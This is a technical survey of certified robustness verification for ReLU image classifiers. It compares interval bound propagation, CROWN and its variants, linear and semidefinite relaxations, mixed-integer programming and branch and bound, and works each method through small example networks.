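# Comparing certified robustness methods for neural networks: tightness, running time and scale under a common implementation

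## What a robustness certificate says and how it is scored

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning whose methods prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's decision about it. Researchers call such a proof a certificate, and the procedure that searches for one a verifier. The field grew out of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an attacker could change an image classifier's prediction almost at will by making an imperceptible change to a test image. The paper named the altered images "adversarial examples". Many defences followed, but attackers repeatedly adapted and defeated them. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, give this cycle as the motive for certification. A certificate covers every attack within its stated limits, including those not yet invented.

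Dozens of methods now produce certificates. A published score depends on the method, the network, the size of the permitted change and the hours of computing, so a fair comparison has to begin by explaining what the score counts.

### The classifier and the adversary

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1, and returns one score per class. It chooses the class with the highest score. Most verifiers handle feed-forward ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer except the last then passes each resulting number through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

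Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. Bollig then keeps the structure but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and −1.03, and it is no longer clear what the network computes. Real classifiers are like the altered network but have thousands or millions of neurons.

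Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that near-linear behaviour is enough to make a neural network sensitive to tiny changes in its input. If every input in a weighted sum of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. Since n may be in the thousands, the sum can change a lot even though no input moves by more than ε. Their one-step attack based on this idea, with ε = 0.25, raised the error of a shallow classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%.

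A certificate holds relative to a threat model, a statement of what the adversary may do. The usual one is the (ℓp, ε)-adversary that Li and colleagues define. This adversary knows the architecture and every weight. It may replace an input x₀ by any x within distance ε of x₀, and it succeeds if the network then outputs anything other than the true label. The permitted inputs form a ball around x₀ with perturbation radius ε, and the norm fixes how to measure distance:

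- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes to all inputs. With two inputs the ball is a diamond.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the ball is a disc.
- ℓ∞ takes the largest change to any one input, and the ball is a square.

Radii for images are often given as fractions of 255, because digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, allows every colour value to move independently by up to 8 steps in either direction, so a stored value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. Radii in different norms are not interchangeable. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so an ℓ2 ball of radius 8/255 is far smaller than the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius.

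Four image collections carry most of the published comparisons.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet | photographs, 200 classes | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | usually cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 |

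The customary ℓ∞ radii differ widely between datasets. *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), uses 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet. A radius of 0.3 would be very large for a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues justify large radii on MNIST on the grounds that each pixel records roughly "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits easily after such a change.

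### Verification as a minimisation

The question whether any x in the ball changes the decision becomes a calculation if one looks at margins. Let f(x) be the vector of class scores, y₀ the true class and y′ some rival class. Li and colleagues define

$$\mathcal{M}(y_0,y')=\min_{x\in B_{p,\epsilon}(x_0)}\; f(x)_{y_0}-f(x)_{y'}$$

For each rival class, certification depends on the smallest lead that the true class keeps over it anywhere in the ball of permitted changes around the input. If this lead is positive for every rival, no permitted change can alter the decision, and the input is certified. A ten-class dataset therefore requires nine minimisations per image, one for each rival.

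Suppose Bollig's small network computes the score of class A, max(x₁, x₂), as above, and class B has the constant score 0.5. The input is (0.8, 0.3) with true class A, and the radius is 0.2 in ℓ∞, so x₁ ranges over [0.6, 1.0] and x₂ over [0.1, 0.5]. The larger of the two is never below 0.6, so the minimum margin is 0.1 and the input is robust. It stays robust for every radius below 0.3.

Suppose instead that a verifier bounds each neuron separately, without tracking how they depend on each other. It finds that x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, that ReLU(x₂) is at least 0.1 and that ReLU(−x₂) is 0. These add up to a lower bound of 0.2 on class A's score, which is below 0.5, so the verifier cannot certify robustness. The bound is valid, but it is lower than necessary because it allows x₂ to be 0.5 in one neuron and 0.1 in the next, which is impossible. This verifier succeeds only for radii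 below 0.1, a third of the true limit. A verifier's tightness is how close its bound comes to the true minimum.

As the example shows, a lower bound on the margin is safe to use because if the bound is positive, the true minimum is too. A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" when the ball contains an adversarial example. Any verifier that relies on valid lower bounds is sound. A complete verifier returns "not verified" only if an adversarial example exists, so given enough time it settles every case. An incomplete verifier may fail to verify a robust input, as the neuron-by-neuron calculation did.

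Soundness can be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic verifier never certifies a non-robust input. A probabilistic verifier rejects any given non-robust input with a probability fixed in advance, for instance 99.9%, taken over the verifier's own random draws. Randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, gives probabilistic certificates. Li and colleagues knew of no verifier that was both complete and probabilistic.

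### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU is linear as long as it stays on (positive input) or off (negative input). If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the minimisation becomes a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. But a naive search over n ReLUs may have to split the problem into 2ⁿ cases, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their algorithm avoided most of the splitting because many ReLUs did not matter for the property being checked. Even so, certifying a single input to a network of that size can take a few hours, according to Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*.

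Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in the original proof. Its proof of hardness encodes 3-SAT, a logical puzzle, as a network whose neurons act as "or", "not" and "and". Network inputs are real numbers, but the puzzle needs true-or-false values, so the construction has to force each input to be 0 or 1. The gadget for this in the earlier proof also allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that uses two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

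Strictly, the NP-complete task is to find an adversarial example, an input in the region with a forbidden output. Verification is the complementary task of proving that there is none, so *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) calls it coNP-hard. The distinction matters in practice because one adversarial example is enough to disprove robustness, while robustness has no comparably short proof in general.

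The hardness does not seem to depend on strange networks or strange input regions. Froese and colleagues prove it for networks with two layers and a single output, and for every input region that contains an open set, which any ball of positive radius does. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide, provided that they may be deep. The one clear exception in these results is that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, as Sälzer and Lange show.

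That leaves two kinds of verifier, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). A complete verifier always gives an answer, but its running time is exponential in the worst case. An incomplete verifier solves an easier, relaxed problem in polynomial time but may not give an answer. Approximation does not avoid this trade-off if its accuracy must be guaranteed. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always certify a radius within a factor of roughly ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons (ln n is about 9 for 10,000 neurons). The theorem covers only ℓ1 perturbations, although Li and colleagues cite it without that restriction.

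These are all worst-case results, and trained networks are often easier to verify. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' own fast verifiers certified radii within a factor of two or three of the exact ones and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Verification has improved considerably since then, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still describe hard cases as often infeasible within a reasonable computing budget.

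### Three accuracies

A verifier checks each input separately, and papers report results as shares of a test set. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at the given radius. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a search, commonly with the standard attack suite AutoAttack, finds no adversarial example.

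The goal is to know a fourth number, the true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that no permitted change can turn into an error. Attacks overestimate it because they can miss adversarial examples, while sound deterministic verifiers underestimate it. Suppose that a network classifies 60 of 100 images correctly, that 40 of those survive an attack and that a verifier certifies 25. The attack has found adversarial examples for 20 of the 60, the verifier has proved that 25 others have none, and the remaining 15 are undecided. True robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 25% and 40%. A better attack or verifier can only narrow this range, the attack by lowering the upper bound and the verifier by raising the lower one.

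The width of that interval varies greatly. The following figures come from Mao and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, which all used the same seven-layer architecture. PGD here means adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. IBP and MTL-IBP are forms of certified training, which makes a network easier to verify.

| Radius (ℓ∞) | Training | Natural (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
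|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈ 0 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | 35.93 | ≈ 0 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

For the IBP network at 2/255, the attack and verifier results are within 0.11 percentage points of each other, so its true robust accuracy on the test set is known almost exactly. For the PGD network, it could be anything up to 72.41%. The zeros are also based on only ten images each. Mao and colleagues tried the first ten and stopped when the verifier certified none of them within 1,000 seconds per image. If a quarter of all images were certifiable within that limit, there would still be about a 1 in 18 chance that ten random ones would all fail. A network with a score near zero may also still be robust. Li and colleagues note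 that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for small adversarially trained networks.

Certified accuracy thus depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit, though formal definitions can obscure this. Mao and colleagues measure the share of inputs that one verifier, MN-BaB, certifies within a time limit. Their formal definition is broader, calling an input certifiably robust if it is robust and some sound verifier exists that certifies it. Taken literally, that includes every robust input, since a complete verifier with unlimited time would certify them all.

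Natural accuracy has to be reported with the other two measures because a classifier can be robust without being accurate. One that always predicts the same class is perfectly robust, but on a balanced ten-class test set it scores 10% on all three measures.

### Why a certificate fails

In the example with 100 images, 75 receive no certificate. The network misclassified 40 of these even without a perturbation, and the attack found adversarial examples for another 20. For the other 15, a result of "not verified" has three possible causes. The input may not be robust, and the attack failed to find the adversarial example. The input may be robust, but the verifier's bound is too loose to prove it, as in the neuron-by-neuron calculation above. Or a complete verifier may have run out of time before reaching an answer.

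Running times give some indication of why a verdict was inconclusive. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on neural-network code with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts came close to the limit. Almost a third came within the first seconds, which the paper interprets as verifiers rejecting the problem, and a longer limit would not help with those. These tools differ from the specialised verifiers in most robustness comparisons, so the proportions may not carry over.

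A cleaner method removes one of the causes by design. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs test cases that are mathematically proven to be robust, so any failure must be the verifier's. It then measures several features of each case and checks which are associated with timeouts. The paper criticizes ordinary practice because analysis usually stops at counting timeouts without explaining them.

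Loose bounds also cause some of the timeouts recorded in a results table. Complete verifiers mostly use branch and bound. They compute a quick bound and, if it is inconclusive, split a neuron into its on and off cases and bound each case again. A looser bound leaves more cases to split, so the verifier takes longer and is more likely to reach the time limit.

The causes matter for a comparison because each has a different remedy. If the input is not robust, only a different network helps. A loose bound calls for a tighter verifier, and a timeout may need only more time or faster hardware. Two verifiers might each certify 25 of the 100 images, where one is incomplete and finishes every image within a second, and the other is complete and reaches a 1,000-second limit on 15 of them. Their certified accuracy is the same, but a longer limit could raise only the complete verifier's score. Mao and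 colleagues found that papers on certified training often compare their own results with numbers quoted from earlier papers, even though the verifier and the time allowed for certification were different.

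## How verifiers bound the output of an ordinary network

Most of the difficulty in verifying a ReLU network comes from neurons that a perturbation can switch on or off. Let z be the input to a ReLU and h = max(z, 0) its output. Suppose a verifier has found limits l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every permitted network input. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it exactly as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier must either enclose the ReLU's graph in a simpler shape or examine the on and off cases separately. Loose limits add to the difficulty because they make the verifier treat some neurons as unstable even though they never change state.

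A network with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods differ:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad \text{margin}=2.5-h_1-h_2$$

Each input may lie anywhere in [−ε, ε], so the perturbation region is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around (0, 0). *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) uses the same hidden layer in a worked example, with ε = 1 and a different output.

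The exact answer can be found by hand. If both neurons are on, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and if both are off it is 0. None of these can exceed 2ε, and the input (ε, 0) reaches 2ε. The smallest margin is therefore 2.5 − 2ε, and the network is robust at every radius below 1.25. A verifier should compute an upper bound on h₁ + h₂ that is as close to 2ε as possible.

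### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method gives every neuron an interval and passes the intervals forward through the layers. This is interval bound propagation (IBP), and the neuron-by-neuron calculation on Bollig's network was an instance of it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store the intervals of a layer as a vector of centres μ and a vector of half-widths r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

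$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the interval after the ReLU.

In the two-input network, each input interval has centre 0 and half-width ε. Both z₁ and z₂ get the interval [−2ε, 2ε], both h₁ and h₂ get [0, 2ε], and h₁ + h₂ is at most 4ε. At ε = 1 the lower bound on the margin is −1.5, which is too low to certify the network. IBP certifies this network only at radii below 0.625, half the true limit.

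The cause is the same as in Bollig's network: h₁ and h₂ cannot both reach 2ε at once, because h₁ does so only when x₂ = ε and h₂ only when x₂ = −ε. A single neuron does not have this problem. Mao and colleagues illustrate IBP with the network 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) on inputs between −1 and 1, and obtain the exact interval, [0, 2].

The loss compounds with depth. Suppose consecutive layers, without ReLUs, each map (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Two such layers give (2x₁, 2x₂), so ten multiply each input by 32. IBP doubles the half-width at every layer and gives 1,024ε, which is 32 times too wide.

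Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of imprecision by merging the last layer with the margin. Suppose that class A scores h + 1 and class B scores h, where h lies between 0 and 2. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 1 for A and at most 2 for B, so the lower bound on A's margin over B is −1. Subtracting the two formulas first shows that the margin is always 1.

### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

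Linear relaxation keeps some of the connection between z and h. For an unstable neuron it replaces the equation h = max(z, 0) by three inequalities:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

On a graph of h against z, the constraints enclose a triangle. Its upper side runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and its two lower sides are the ReLU. The triangle contains every point of the ReLU between z = l and z = u, so any bound that holds throughout the triangle also holds for the network.

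If l and u are exact, the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and this property makes fast optimisation possible. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true h is 0 but the triangle extends up to −ul/(u − l). In the two-input network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the upper side is h ≤ z/2 + ε and the error at z = 0 can reach ε.

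### Carrying lines back to the input

CROWN, a verifier that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, uses the triangle without an optimisation solver. It works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs h of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable h by a single line. Where h has a negative weight, a large h makes the margin small, so the upper side of the triangle gives a safe bound. Where h has a positive weight, use a lower line h ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1.
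3. Replace each z by its formula in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms.
4. Repeat for each earlier layer until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds the true margin. Its minimum over an ℓp ball of radius ε around x₀ has a closed form, a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm ‖a‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients for an ℓ∞ ball, and the Euclidean length of a for an ℓ2 ball.

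In the two-input network both neurons have weight −1, so the upper side applies to both:

$$\text{margin}\;\ge\;2.5-\left(\tfrac{z_1}{2}+\varepsilon\right)-\left(\tfrac{z_2}{2}+\varepsilon\right)\;=\;2.5-2\varepsilon-x_1\;\ge\;2.5-3\varepsilon$$

The terms in x₂ cancel, which cannot happen in IBP because its intervals do not record which inputs they came from. The bound on h₁ + h₂ falls from 4ε to 3ε, and the certified radius rises to 0.833. The margin bound at ε = 1 is −0.5, which is still too low for a certificate.

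The substitution needs l and u for every unstable neuron in advance. CROWN finds them by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output and carrying its formula back to the input, layer by layer. Because l and u change with ε, the final bound in a deep network is a complicated function of ε, so Zhang and colleagues find the largest certifiable radius by binary search. CROWN also handles activation functions other than ReLU, such as tanh and sigmoid, because it only requires a line above the curve and a line below it.

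DeepPoly, another widely used verifier, uses the same idea. As Singh and colleagues describe it, it stores two linear expressions and two numerical limits for each neuron, and substitutes the expressions backwards through the layers. Like CROWN, it bounds each unstable ReLU from below with one line, where the triangle uses two, so each substitution gives a single linear function.

### Choosing the lower slope

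Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, since αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative, but the choice of α affects how tight the bound is. Fast-Lin, one of the fast verifiers of Weng and colleagues, uses α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. On two larger networks, CROWN's rule raised the average certified radius by 19 to 26% over Fast-Lin.

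A small area does not guarantee a good bound on the final output. Suppose that the quantity of interest in the two-input network is h₁ − h₂ at ε = 1. Its true minimum is −2, at the input (1, −1). For the neuron h₁, u = |l| = 2, so CROWN chooses α = 1 and obtains

$$h_1-h_2\;\ge\; z_1-\tfrac{z_2}{2}-1\;=\;\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac32x_2-1\;\ge\;-3$$

With α = 0, the bound would have been exactly −2. IBP also gives −2, because h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so IBP can give tighter bounds than CROWN on some quantities. In Singh and colleagues' worked example, where u and |l| are also equal, DeepPoly uses the lower bound h ≥ 0, which is the better choice for h₁ − h₂.

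*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as parameters to optimise, a method now known as α-CROWN. For h₁ − h₂, the bound as a function of α is −1 − |α − ½| − |α + ½|. Starting from α = 1, gradient ascent lowers α and raises the bound from −3 to −2, which it reaches at α = ½. Every α along the way gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps without risking a false certificate. Optimising α does not improve the bound on the margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, because both neurons have negative weights and the calculation uses no lower line. The upper bound on h₁ + h₂ stays at 3ε.

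### The full linear programme

A linear programme minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, and standard solvers find the exact minimum. A verifier can give such a solver all three sides of every triangle and the equations that connect the layers. In the two-input network the answer is again 3ε. At ε = 1 the solver might return x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5. The real network gives h₁ = h₂ = 1 at that input, but the constraints allow 1.5 because it lies on the upper side of each triangle.

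Keeping both lower sides gives no tighter a bound than the best single lower line. Xu and colleagues draw on an earlier result that the slopes α correspond to the dual variables of the linear programme. Every setting of the dual variables gives a bound on the original problem, and for a linear programme the best setting gives the exact optimum. So if both methods use the same l and u for every neuron, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear programme.

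α-CROWN can even do better, because the slopes in earlier layers also affect l and u in later ones. It can adjust all of these together, whereas the linear programme takes fixed limits and so has fixed triangles. The two-input network has only one hidden layer and its limits are already exact, so there is nothing to gain there. In a deep network, a small improvement in l and u can shrink many triangles or make some neurons stable.

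Relaxing each ReLU separately still limits how tight the bounds can be, whatever slopes are chosen. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* studies this limit.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangles in the two-input network allow z₁ and z₂ to both equal 2ε at the same time. No input produces that pair, because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ is at most 2ε. The difference z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂ is bounded in the same way, so the pairs that do occur form the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2ε, which has half the area of the square described by the separate intervals.

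The k-ReLU method of Singh and colleagues uses such dependencies by relaxing k neurons of one layer jointly. It first uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of the k values z with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, or eight for a pair of neurons. It then cuts the resulting region into as many as 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of on and off states. Within each piece, every ReLU is linear and the description is exact. The method then computes the convex hull of the pieces, the smallest convex region that contains them all, and adds the hull's inequalities to the linear programme.

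For the two-input network the hull contributes one useful inequality:

$$2h_1+2h_2-z_1-z_2\;\le\;2\varepsilon$$

It is the diamond in another form, because 2·ReLU(z) − z = |z|. Rearranging gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ ε + x₁ ≤ 2ε, which is the exact bound. The margin bound at ε = 1 is now +0.5, and the certified radius is 1.25, which is the true radius.

On a real network the relaxation is rarely exact, but the gain from grouping neurons can be large. Singh and colleagues passed an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.015 through an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons and measured the volume of the box that enclosed the outputs. The volume fell from about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with separate triangles to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. Because the box has one dimension for each of the ten classes, the nine-million-fold reduction from triangles to pairs corresponds to sides only about five times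 shorter on average.

Relaxing a whole layer jointly would be tighter still, but the time needed to compute the exact hull grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses many overlapping groups, typically of three to five neurons. A layer of 200 neurons contains about 1.3 million groups of three, so PRIMA divides the layer into smaller sets and picks groups within each set that overlap only to a limited extent. It also replaces the exact hull with an approximation that takes polynomial time to compute and still contains every possible output. This allows it to process up to a hundred times as many groups as earlier methods.

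Another approach relaxes one neuron at a time, but in terms of all its inputs. The triangle bounds h₁ using only the sum x₁ + x₂. But h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is also at most ε + x₂ throughout the region, because x₁ ≤ ε and ε + x₂ is never negative. Similarly, h₂ ≤ ε − x₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 2ε again, without a joint hull of the two neurons. According to Li and colleagues, the tightest relaxation of this kind may need exponentially many inequalities, so verifiers that use it select the most useful ones.

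### Semidefinite relaxation

A ReLU also has an exact description by a quadratic equation:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h^2=hz$$

The equation leaves only h = 0 or h = z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. The products of variables make the problem hard. Semidefinite relaxation puts the number 1 and all the network's variables into a vector v and treats each product of two entries of v as a separate unknown, an entry of a matrix P. The true products satisfy P = vvᵀ, which has rank 1. The relaxation drops the rank condition and requires only that P be positive semidefinite, a matrix version of the rule that squares cannot be negative. This makes the problem convex, but the entry of P that represents a variable's square can exceed the actual square.

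The effect on the two-input network can be worked out by hand if the input limits enter as x₁² ≤ ε² and x₂² ≤ ε². Let g₁ = h₁ − z₁/2 and g₂ = h₂ − z₂/2. The quadratic equations then become g₁² = z₁²/4 and g₂² = z₂²/4, and h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + g₁ + g₂. The constraints limit the squares of z₁ and z₂ only through their sum, z₁² + z₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4ε². So g₁ and g₂ can each be ε/√2, for a total of √2ε, whereas the diamond would limit their total to ε. The bound on h₁ + h₂ is therefore (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. At ε = 1 the margin bound is about 0.09, which is enough for a certificate, and the certified radius is about 1.04.

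The result lies between separate triangle relaxations and the joint relaxation in tightness. Li and colleagues also place semidefinite methods there, based on experiments with real networks.

### What these bounds cost

The following complexity formulas are for a fully connected network with L layers of w neurons each. They come from Li and colleagues except where the table lists another source.

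| Method | Bound on h₁ + h₂ | Margin bound at ε = 1 | Certified radius | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4ε | −1.5 | 0.625 | Lw² |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3ε | −0.5 | 0.833 | Lw³; L²w³ in Zhang and colleagues' count for CROWN |
| Full linear programme | 3ε | −0.5 | 0.833 | polynomial in L and w |
| Semidefinite | 2.41ε | 0.09 | 1.04 | polynomial in L and w |
| Multi-neuron | 2ε | 0.5 | 1.25 | from Lw³ to 2^(Lw), adjustable |

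IBP multiplies a weight matrix by a vector twice per layer, once for the centres and once for the half-widths. Classifying an image takes one such product per layer, so IBP takes about as much computation as classifying two images. In a network with w neurons per layer, CROWN carries w coefficients backwards for each of the w neurons whose limits it needs, which multiplies the work per layer by w. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the computation by four for IBP and by eight for CROWN.

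The two formulas for CROWN differ because they include different passes. One backward pass from a layer to the input takes up to Lw³ steps, which matches the entry in Li and colleagues' table. Zhang and colleagues also count the passes that compute l and u for all the earlier layers, which gives a second factor of L. CROWN took about a minute on a single processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. α-CROWN repeats the calculation for each gradient step.

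Polynomial-time methods vary widely in running time. In its tightest form, the linear programme computes l and u for every neuron by solving further linear programmes, and Li and colleagues report that verifying one input to a typical CIFAR-10 network this way takes hours to days. Semidefinite verification of a network with about a thousand neurons takes several hours to a day, even with a specialised solver. Both are often slower than methods whose worst-case running time is exponential. Another advantage of CROWN over the linear programme is that it consists almost entirely of matrix products, which graphics processors (GPUs) carry out in parallel.

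### Exact answers by mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer programme is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe an unstable ReLU exactly with one additional variable t, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le u\,t,\quad h\le z-l\,(1-t),\quad t\in\{0,1\}$$

If t = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z. If t = 0, the inequality h ≤ ut forces h = 0. Allowing t to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the constraints back into the triangle. A mixed-integer solver starts from this triangle relaxation, then determines whether each unstable neuron is on or off. Two unstable neurons have at most four combinations of states, and the solver finds the exact bound of 2ε.

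The number of combinations can reach 2^(Lw), so users set a time limit. Gowal and colleagues gave a commercial solver ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they solved the linear relaxation instead. If that also failed, they counted the image as attackable.

Another exact method encodes each neuron as either "off and h = 0" or "on and h = z" and passes these conditions to a general-purpose logic solver. Li and colleagues put its practical limit at networks with hundreds of neurons, which is too few even for MNIST.

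### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, or branches, by fixing on and off states, and bounds each branch with one of the fast incomplete methods. A branch needs no further splitting once its lower bound is positive, and the search ends if an attack finds an input with a negative margin. The overall lower bound is the smallest lower bound among the remaining branches.

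At ε = 1 the two-input network goes through the following steps with the triangle relaxation.

| Branch | Formula that bounds h₁ + h₂ | Largest value | Margin bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 | 3 | −0.5 | split h₁ |
| h₁ off | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | 0.5 | verified |
| h₁ on | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 | −0.5 | split h₂ |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 0.5 | verified |
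| h₁ on, h₂ on | 2x₁ | 2 | 0.5 | verified |

Turning h₁ off removes it from the sum, and that branch needs no further split. With h₁ on, the bound does not change, because the formula is largest at the input (1, 1). There z₂ is 0, where the triangle around h₂ has its largest error, and the relaxation allows h₂ to be 1 when it should be 0. Splitting h₂ removes the error, and the verifier computes five bounds in total. The worst-case running time still grows as 2^(Lw), as it does for mixed-integer programming.

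At ε = 1.3, a simple attack can disprove robustness before the search begins, because the input (1.3, 0) gives h₁ = h₂ = 1.3 and a margin of −0.1.

Older verifiers of this type solved a linear programme in every branch. CROWN is much faster, but it has no natural way to use the conditions that define a branch. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds them through Lagrange multipliers, non-negative numbers β that weight each condition as a term added to the quantity being bounded.

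Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂ in the branch where h₁ is off, again at ε = 1. Without the branch condition, the bound is 3. The condition is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) for any β ≥ 0 cannot decrease the value, and any upper bound on the result also holds for 2x₁ + x₂. The result is at most |2 − β| + |1 − β|, which equals 3 at β = 0 and falls to 1, the true maximum in the branch, at β = 1. β-CROWN optimises the multipliers together with the slopes α by gradient steps, and as with the slopes, stopping early leaves a valid bound.

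Branch conditions also matter for completeness. If one neuron receives x₁ − 0.5 and another receives x₁, no input turns the first on and the second off. Solving a linear programme shows that this branch is empty. CROWN without the conditions still computes a lower bound on the margin, which may be negative, and once every neuron has been split, the verifier can't split further to settle the branch. Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds is incomplete for this reason, and they call a linear-programming solver when a branch needs this check. Multipliers can also show that a branch is empty. Here the conditions are x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ ≤ 0, and giving both the same multiplier β adds 0.5β to the lower bound. The bound grows without limit as β increases, so the verifier can close the branch.

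Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound with β-CROWN runs up to three orders of magnitude faster than versions based on linear programmes. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines β-CROWN with optimised slopes, and it won the field's annual competition in 2021 and 2022. MN-BaB, the verifier in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, adds multi-neuron constraints to branch and bound.

If time runs out, the lowest bound among the open branches is still a valid bound for the whole region. Wang and colleagues also use their method this way, as an incomplete verifier.

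### Which neuron to split, and when to add constraints

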